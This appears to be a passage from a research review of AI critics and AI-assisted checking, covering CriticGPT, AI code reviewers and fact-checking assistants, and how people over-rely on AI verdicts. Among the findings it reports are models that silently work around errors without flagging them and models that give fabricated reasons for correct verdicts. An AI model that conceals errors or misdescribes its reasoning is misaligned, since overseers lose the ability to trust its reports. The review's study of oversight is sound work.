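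Models also give bad reasons for correct verdicts. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of models' correct verdicts on security flaws in code came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Two security experts checked four models' explanations for 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The models identified the right type of flaw in at most 16% of cases. Benchmarks can miss this problem. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an earlier benchmark for treating a critique as good whenever its verdict was correct.

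A model can seem to have knowledge it can't express when its threshold for answering "yes" is simply too low. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its preference for "yes" over "no" was still usually stronger for the valid conclusions, and raising the threshold for a "yes" increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. A critic with the same fault would approve answers that it had ranked as doubtful.

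### When the critic says nothing

In the 2022 experiment, half of the labelers had no critic and the other half always saw critiques, so the study can't show how people react when a critic finds no fault. Many products would show a critique only when the critic produces one. When none appears, the critic may have missed a flaw or detected signs of one that it could not describe.

The reviewing model may also have relied on the wrong source. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether AI models noticed when answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. Given only the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When it was also given a line from an incomplete record that listed the old document as still in force, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine. For most of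 the missed answers, the models reported no problems at all, so a user would have seen a clean review from a model that could have found the error. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four models, but it also brought back false alarms.

A critic can be inconsistent even without misleading information. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5 explained an error well in one proof but did not mention the same kind of error in another.

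Models can also work around an error without reporting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models. On grade-school problems, the models left the mistake uncorrected in their reasoning but still reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. When the models had made the mistakes themselves, they rarely reached the right answer without correcting them.

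When a model finds no problems in its own answer, that is especially weak evidence that the answer is correct. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. But *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested often failed to correct errors in their own output, even when they could correct the same errors in someone else's text. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made corrections more likely, so the models had some ability to correct themselves that they weren't using.

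The format of the request may therefore matter. OpenAI's critic received every summary as text to review, in the same format whoever had written it, while a chatbot that checks its last reply sees that reply as its own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing an answer in a new session for this reason, but it did not measure whether this removes the blind spot. A new session also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tested critics on reasoning about audio, even some of the strongest critics were noticeably worse at judging their own reasoning than that of other models.

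## AI critiques of code

Reviewers can check a claim about a bug more easily than a complaint about a summary, because they can often run the program. In June 2024, two years after its work on summaries, OpenAI published CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. It caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, and reviewers who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques. But in the one test where people had to tell correct code from incorrect code, critiques did not clearly help them.

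AI reviewers are now a routine part of software work. Developers act on many of the AI reviewers' comments, but there is little evidence that people find more of the serious bugs when they have an AI review.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI built CriticGPT for the contractors whose ratings steer ChatGPT's training. As ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler, the contractors had more trouble spotting them.

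*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked for a Python function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir", so it would also open a file in "/safedir_private". CriticGPT quoted that line, explained the weakness and suggested a safer check. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which is a quibble at most.

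Training such a critic is hard because the people who rate its critiques may not know what is wrong with the code. They may be unable to confirm an obscure claim, or may not notice that a critique missed the worst bug. Much of the code also has no serious bug to find. The researchers therefore had contractors add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code, which they called "tampering". The contractors then described each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the code and were supposed to check that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

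The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and also gave it an overall rating. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and further training pushed the critic toward critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics that learned only from unaltered code did far worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less often without a known bug to check against.

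### More bugs caught, more bugs invented

A long list of objections is more likely to include the real bug, but also a false one. McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They did not know which balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones would help contractors most, so they designed a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets the operator choose.

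The search forces the critic to start quoting a passage of the code, which commits it to making a comment. The critic writes four versions, and the reward model picks the best two. The critic must then quote another passage and continue from each of these. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, and the search selects the one with the highest total:

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

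The number λ sets how much each extra comment adds to a critique's total. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and contains two comments, while another scores 1.4 and contains five. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising λ to 0.3 changes the totals to 2.6 and 2.9, which puts the longer one ahead. The researchers tried four settings, which produced about two, three, four and five comments on average, and the standard version of CriticGPT used the setting that produced four.

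Training can improve the trade-off itself, while the search only sets where on it the critiques fall. Without the search, CriticGPT caught more of the real bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and a larger share of its claims were true. Even so, the researchers describe the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks as "still quite high".

### People and the critic together

The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT errors that a contractor had already caught. Neither set was a neutral test, because the planted bugs resembled the critic's training material and the natural bugs were all ones that a person could find. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

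Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time on natural bugs, and preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the human reviews being shorter, but also to reviewers not knowing the relevant Python libraries and to some bugs being hard to spot.

These percentages measure the preferences of raters, who often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned a known bug. In both tests, raters could see a description of the known bug, which made their preferences more consistent, but the 63% is still weaker evidence than a count of bugs caught.

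In another condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The table compares the results on natural bugs.

| | Person alone | CriticGPT alone | Person with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | Lowest | Higher | About the same as CriticGPT alone |
| Invented bugs and nitpicks | Fewest | Most | In between |
| How often raters preferred it to a person alone | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

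Reviewers mostly kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added or reworded comments. Teams of a reviewer and the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone because the reviewers deleted some of its false claims. Deleting comments can't reveal a bug that the critic missed, so the teams were no more thorough than the critic alone.

Reviewers with CriticGPT submitted more invented bugs and nitpicks than reviewers without it, so they must have accepted some from CriticGPT that they would not have made themselves. The published counts of kept and deleted comments don't separate true comments from false ones, so they don't show how well reviewers distinguished the two.

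McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic's invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. OpenAI confirms that trainers sometimes mislabeled answers after seeing invented problems, but does not report how often. McAleese and colleagues also warn that a critic might introduce the same bias into many labels at once, which could harm the model trained on them.

### Errors in answers rated flawless

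The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors reviewed "flawless" answers again without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

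The critic probably found errors that people had missed, but the comparison exaggerates how much reading its critiques helped. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had objected to, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic tends to object to worse answers, people would have found more problems in that group without reading the critiques. Some reviewers may also have marked down good answers because the critique sounded convincing. A second review of the answers the critic objected to, without the critiques, would have separated these effects.

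### Choosing between right and wrong code

All the code experiments described so far used programs with known bugs, so they can't show whether critiques make people reject good programs. An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to testing this. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming competition problem, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices, and the researchers call the results "broadly negative".

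They suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. It had only one attempt at each critique, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce solutions that were hard to tell apart. The critic was also an early version without the search method. A stronger critic might have helped, but this was the paper's most direct test of whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, and it does not support the idea that more thorough critiques lead to better judgments.

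The paper also examines whether models can detect flaws they can't explain, a question Saunders and colleagues had raised about summaries. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still named the planted bug about 54% of the time. So asking for a critique of code sometimes brought out knowledge that asking for a verdict did not.

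### What an AI review does to a human one

OpenAI's contractors were paid to review ChatGPT's answers, but most code review happens among professional developers. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers, nearly all of them professionals, reviewed small Java and Python programs containing 48 planted problems in total. Most of the problems made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave wrongly.

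Participants wrote some reviews from scratch and others starting from a review by GPT-4. For a third set of reviews, they started from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers had written that review but told participants that an AI had produced it. Each condition had 24 reviews.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
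| Problems reported, planted or not (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review made people's reports longer but did not help them find more of the planted problems. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the extra ones that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the extra ones GPT-4 found averaged 1.6. GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already fairly clear, but missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

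GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and participants kept most of what was in them. If they had searched the rest of the code as well as unaided reviewers did, they should have found well over 50%. A rough calculation suggests that they found at most about a fifth of the problems GPT-4 had missed. Some of those may have been harder to find, but participants also stayed close to the lines GPT-4 had commented on. Their reports covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for people without an AI review.

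This fits the earlier point that a critic flagging too few errors can leave its users no better off than without it. The complete review contained no false comments, so that condition can't show whether participants checked the review or just copied it.

The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, and with only 24 reviews per condition, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own. That would not save time, but it would keep the AI's review from influencing where people look.

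### AI reviewers in everyday use

Developers usually submit a change to a shared program as a "pull request", which colleagues review before merging it. AI reviewers now comment on many of these. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company by October 2025.

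Unlike CriticGPT, the newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code. It also gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to finding every bug, because developers stop using a noisy tool. The reviewer should post a comment only when this sum is high enough:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose a comment has an 80% chance of being correct and, if correct, would save an hour of repairs. Checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. Its expected value is 48 − 10 − 2, or 36 minutes. A comment that is certainly right about a typo, but saves one minute and takes two to check, has a negative value and should not appear. Under this approach, the reviewer also omits some comments that would have identified real bugs.

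#### How many comments developers act on

At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 open-source Python projects. Project members had marked 72.9% of the comments by GitHub's Copilot as resolved, compared with 67.2% of those by Cursor and 54.8% of those by OpenAI's Codex. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved, so the resolution rate varies widely between settings.

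A tool with a higher resolution rate doesn't necessarily find more bugs. Among the comments that developers resolved, 88.6% of Codex's were about code that didn't work properly, compared with 18.1% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's were about documentation or other ways to write the same code. Developers resolved 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made fix, compared with 64.6% of those that didn't, perhaps because accepting a fix takes a single click. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of 16 AI review tools on GitHub, likewise found that short comments with code snippets were more likely to lead to changes.

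Marking a comment as resolved is also weak evidence that it was right. A developer can close a discussion without changing anything, or accept a pointless edit to get their change approved. Developers also accept some comments that stay unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments in which the developer had replied, and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them.

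#### How many are wrong or trivial

In the same 470 discussions, developers rejected 112 comments because the code was written that way on purpose, 67 as incorrect, and 11 as worthless. These counts don't give an overall error rate, because only about 7% of unresolved comments received a reply.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human reviews of 179 pull requests with ChatGPT's later reviews of the same pull requests. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that the human reviewers had made. It also raised many others, of which about 40% were meaningful improvements that the human reviewers had not asked for. An AI review could therefore add to a human one but would be a poor replacement for it.

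Newer models still miss many known bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity defects in real code and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones, even in a setup where it reflected on its work and tried again. Three expert developers labeled 60 of its reviews, and agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. If experts disagree this much, any figure for the share of bad comments depends partly on who judges them.

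Even the developers of these tools find the comments hard to judge. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes rejecting comments on her own code, then finding after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right. A developer with less time would have counted those comments as false alarms.

### Whether people read less

The clearest evidence that AI review displaces human review comes from one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. The paper reports no sudden drop in quality. For example, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature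 in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But this measure doesn't separate out the changes that skipped human review, and it would miss bugs that surface after two weeks.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 open-source project maintainers who started using Copilot's reviewer with 1,902 who had not. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, each with about 14% more review comments, so the AI reviewer did not reduce their workload. Pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were merged slightly faster than others if people had submitted them, but more slowly if automated accounts had. More comments don't necessarily mean more careful reading, especially if some of them came from Copilot, and none of these measures shows whether people caught more bugs.

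Other studies find that people look less closely at code that AI has written. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations that work on AI, found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote about a third as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted code as on code in early 2024, and just under half as many on other code.

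*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites studies of AI-written changes that people merged without comment. Code quality did not explain the lack of comments in those studies, though more approvals and fewer comments could be reasonable if the agents' code had improved.

These studies examine the effect of who wrote the code, or of AI review in general, and none isolates the effect of a clean review, in which the AI critic reports no problems. The evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. Trębacz says that some people at OpenAI have begun to treat the AI reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe, though she does not think the problem is widespread yet. Trębacz and colleagues report, without giving figures, that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes. This suggests that AI review catches more bugs than any loss of human attention lets through. A company could measure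 the effect of clean reviews by hiding them from a random half of its developers and comparing how many bugs each group finds.

The risk may be greatest when an AI also wrote the code. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the reviewer might share the writer's blind spots. Code changes followed 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for those written by people. With little computing time, the reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both, though the two sets of changes may have differed in difficulty.

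### Datasets of known flaws

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, offer five datasets for testing critics, with both correct solutions and flawed ones in which experts have identified the error. They contain:

- 319 solutions to medical exam questions
- 396 solutions to graduate-level science questions
- 190 solutions to problems in mathematics and related fields
- 1,296 arguments about whether a Python program is correct
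- 452 solutions in law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, with expert notes on each sentence

Some of the flaws are natural errors by models, while experts or models planted others on purpose.

The paper tested models from 2024 and 2025 on two tasks: deciding whether a solution was correct, and naming the flaw if it was not. It scored the first task with F1, which reaches 1 only if the model accepts every correct solution and no flawed one. For the second, another AI model judged whether the tested model had named the same flaw as the expert.

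| | Right or wrong (F1): best model | Right or wrong (F1): experts | Flaw named: best model | Flaw named: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Science questions | 0.80 | – | 69% | – |
| Arguments about Python code | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Python arguments with the right verdict but a faulty reason | – | – | 40% | 26% |

On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the flaw. A critic like that might help users decide which answers to check, but would give them poor reasons.

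The last row is the most relevant to people who use critics. Each argument in it reaches the correct verdict on a program but misdescribes what is wrong with it, much like a critique that rejects buggy code because of a bug that isn't there. Experts identified the mistake in the argument only about a quarter of the time, though the low rate may partly reflect disagreement over how to describe the same mistake. A developer who accepts such a critique would be right to reject the code but might then fix the wrong line.

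## AI assistants for fact-checking

To check a chatbot's factual claim, a person has to find a source and decide whether it supports the claim. An AI assistant can do the searching and then show the person its sources, its reasoning, its verdict, or all three. Researchers can vary what the assistant shows to test whether people start deferring to it instead of the chatbot. In two such experiments, people who saw a wrong verdict and the reasons for it did worse than people who had no help, while people who saw only sources did not. In a third experiment, which used logic questions instead of factual claims, explanations helped people correct a model's mistakes.

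### What the raters saw

In the largest of these experiments, from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers judged whether single sentences from replies by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. In one example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had already labeled each sentence, and the majority label counted as the correct answer.

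The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on the work of human fact-checkers. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out verbatim quotes, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

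Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters without help 75.1%, so a person had little to add on a typical sentence. The main analysis covers only the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, and individual raters without help did better. A company would also have the most reason to send these sentences to a person.

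About 720 people, roughly 72 in each of ten groups, rated an average of 36 sentences each. One group had no assistant but could search the web. The other nine groups saw different parts of the assistant's work.

A sample display about strawberries shows how much these parts can differ. The assistant gives the verdict "Accurate" to the claim that strawberries supply a significant portion of a person's daily vitamin C needs. It reasons that adults need 40 milligrams a day and that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8. Raters who see only the quotes have to make this comparison themselves. They may also notice a quote that the assistant's reasoning does not mention, which says that fresh strawberries generally contain 5 to 50 milligrams per 100 grams.

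### When the assistant was wrong

The table gives the share of correct ratings on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

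Raters who saw everything did very well when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters and slightly worse than chance. These effects nearly canceled out, so their overall accuracy was not significantly better than that of unaided raters. Only the display with search results and quotes significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the assistant's verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong.

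d′ measures how well raters told right verdicts from wrong ones. Unaided raters could not see the assistant's verdict, but they reached the same conclusion in 71.3% of the cases where it was right and 38.5% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.85. With the full display, agreement rose to 86% and about 55%, respectively. d′ was about 0.95, an increase that could easily be due to chance. With search results and quotes, d′ was about 1.18. The full display mostly made people agree with the assistant more often, while search results and quotes improved their judgment.

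Showing raters a confidence figure did not solve the problem. Raters who saw it along with everything else were right 84% of the time when the assistant was right, but they still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong. This happened even though every verdict in this analysis came with a sign of doubt, since the display labeled even 65% confidence as "low".

Jain and colleagues conclude that people rely too much on a verdict when it comes with reasoning and evidence or with a confidence figure. A wrong verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy. But the drop for a verdict with a confidence figure only just reached significance, and the drop for at least one other display was almost as large but not significant. The finding that a verdict did the most harm when it came with reasoning and evidence is better supported.

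### Why quotes misled people less

If the assistant finds the right source but misreads it, its verdict can be wrong even though the quote is sound, and a rater who sees only the quote can still reach the right answer. Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted the sentences by the assistant's final verdict and did not check whether each piece of evidence was misleading. The 64.0% therefore doesn't show that people can resist bad evidence. Testing that would require quotes that are false, out of date or out of context.

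Extra time doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Every kind of help slowed raters down, but those who saw only search results took longest and were right 68.7% of the time, about the same as unaided raters. It apparently mattered that the assistant had picked out the relevant quotes from the results.

Evidence can help only people who read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, along with a certainty figure. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could click to open two passages of evidence for each claim. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened one. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues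 cite, people followed links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time, so having the evidence already on the page may matter a lot.

Participants said the evidence was their most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used it less when they also had an explanation. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. An explanation can therefore replace the evidence it summarizes, especially for more trusting users, who most need to check.

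The pilot sessions for this study suggest how to prevent that. At first, participants had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the passages and ignored the AI. To study how people use the AI, the researchers added a five-minute limit and instead asked participants to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Only three people had tried the original version, but it seems that people can rely on evidence over an AI when they have time and must answer the question themselves.

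### Warnings, bonuses and practice

Google DeepMind's raters relied on the assistant's wrong verdicts despite being warned about its errors. A tutorial told them that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, and the display also warned that the assistant's information could be misleading.

Paying raters more for accuracy didn't help much either. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the assistant had got wrong, unaided raters were 67.1% accurate with this bonus and 61.4% accurate without it. But raters who saw the assistant's verdict, reasoning and evidence still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters. Higher pay had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but extra care may not have helped here, because a careful reader can still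 find a wrong explanation persuasive.

Practice changed the results more. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters later, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotes no longer helped significantly, and the full display with a confidence figure lowered overall accuracy to 70.0%. Raters who have become better than the assistant lose more by deferring to it, so a display that is harmless for beginners can make experienced reviewers less accurate.

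The researchers also tested letting the assistant's verdict stand when its confidence was above 62% and having people decide the rest by majority vote. Across all 1,918 sentences, this method was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotes, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. The 91.3% may partly reflect practice, because anyone from the earlier experiments could take part again. The later, more practiced raters reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may inflate all of these results except the assistant's own.

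*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, the "rubber-stamp effect", among people who check a model's ratings of search results. People who see the model's label first tend to accept it even when it is clearly wrong, and as they tire, their checking turns into passive agreement. The paper proposes planting some wrong labels and rewarding people for catching them. This would show an employer whether reviewers are still paying attention, but only to the kinds of error that were planted.

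### Search results or an explanation

Si and colleagues made a similar comparison two years earlier in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection of statements that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search tool had found for each claim. A third saw each claim with a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which had read the same passages and gave the right verdict 78% of the time.

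Overall, people were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They spent 1.01 minutes on each claim with the explanation, compared with 2.53 with the passages. The explanation looks like the better tool on these overall figures, but the comparison changes when the claims are divided by whether the explanation's verdict was right.

| What people saw | Explanation's verdict right | Explanation's verdict wrong |
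|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People with a wrong explanation did worse than people who were mostly guessing. People also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they didn't notice the difference. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

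When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The model called this false, but wrote in its explanation that Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York City. If a model contradicted itself less often, readers would have fewer chances to catch its errors this way.

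Showing passages beside the explanation may not protect people from its mistakes. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw both were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the passages alone. The group that saw both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they seem to have read the passages. Each group made only about 70 judgments of this kind, so the gap could be chance. But in the DeepMind study, which had many more judgments, raters who saw quotes also did worse on wrong verdicts when they were shown the verdict and the reasoning.

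### Explanations for both sides

In the last group, people saw the model's arguments that the claim was true and that it was false side by side, with no single verdict. When the ordinary explanation would have been wrong, their accuracy was 56%, compared with 35% for people given the ordinary explanation. When it would have been right, their accuracy was 73%, compared with 87%. Because the ordinary explanation was right far more often than it was wrong, a rough calculation puts overall accuracy lower with two-sided explanations (69%) than with ordinary ones (74%).

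The value of d′ is about the same for two-sided explanations (0.76) and ordinary ones (0.74). It is 0.91 for the passages, although the groups are too small for any of these differences to be reliable. So the two-sided format made people less deferential, but there is no sign that it helped them tell when the model was right.

Some of the model's arguments for the wrong side were hard to dismiss. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. The model repeated that ranking when it argued for the claim, and gave the correct ranking, fifth, when it argued against it. A reader who doesn't already know the ranking can't tell which is right by comparing the two explanations. Other arguments were easier to dismiss. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When the model argued against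 this claim, it counted proposed missions as visits and treated 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13".

In 41.8% of the judgments that Si and colleagues analyzed, people chose the side that seemed stronger or more convincing. In another 26.9%, both explanations reached the same conclusion because the model had failed to argue for one of the sides it was assigned, and people accepted that conclusion. This agreement is a useful cue because it shows that the model could produce little support for one side. But newer models that can argue for any claim might no longer provide this cue.

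Jain and colleagues also tried a two-sided display, a simple form of debate with one turn for each side. Accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of unaided raters. The display neither misled people when the assistant was wrong nor helped them when it was right. Raters may have ignored it, because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue for a given side.

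### One critique and four reviewers

A critique can influence a reviewer's verdict without containing one. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever criticizes a scientific paper should not also decide how much the criticism counts. They tried this on one paper that ICLR, a machine learning conference, had rejected in 2025. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique without a score. Four recruited reviewers (three researchers and a PhD student) read the critique and rated the paper. They could also read the paper, and two did.

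They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. On the conference's scale, 3 means reject, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold, 6 is just above it, and 8 means accept. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique, with its long lists of strengths and weaknesses, may have pulled everyone's scores toward the middle.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but a trial with four people gives it little support. Half of the original reviewers also gave the paper a borderline score. If half of all suitable reviewers would do the same without any critique, four new reviewers would all do so about one time in 16. The researchers picked this paper partly because its reviewers disagreed strongly, so a new group would probably have disagreed less in any case. No one in the trial rated the paper without seeing the critique. The original ratings also came after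 the authors had replied to their reviewers, a step the trial left out.

Even if the critique narrowed the range of ratings, the new ratings may not be worse. Nobody knows what score the paper deserved, and ratings of 3 and 8 can't both be right. The critique would be harmful if reviewers repeated its mistakes or overlooked problems it had missed. To test this, researchers could use papers with known errors and give the critique to a random half of the reviewers.

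The reviewers don't seem to have adopted ChatGPT's opinion of the paper. When the researchers asked it to score the paper based on its critique, it gave an 8 and found no faults in the critique. Any influence the critique had on the reviewers probably came from the issues it raised. All four found the task easier than a normal review, and three thought the quality of their work improved. The fourth, who had opened the paper, thought it got worse and worried that the critique might be biased or poorly checked.

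### Where explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, report a result that seems to contradict the fact-checking studies. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions, each with four possible answers, from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. All students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong, and three of the four groups also saw additional material.

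| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT's probability for each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

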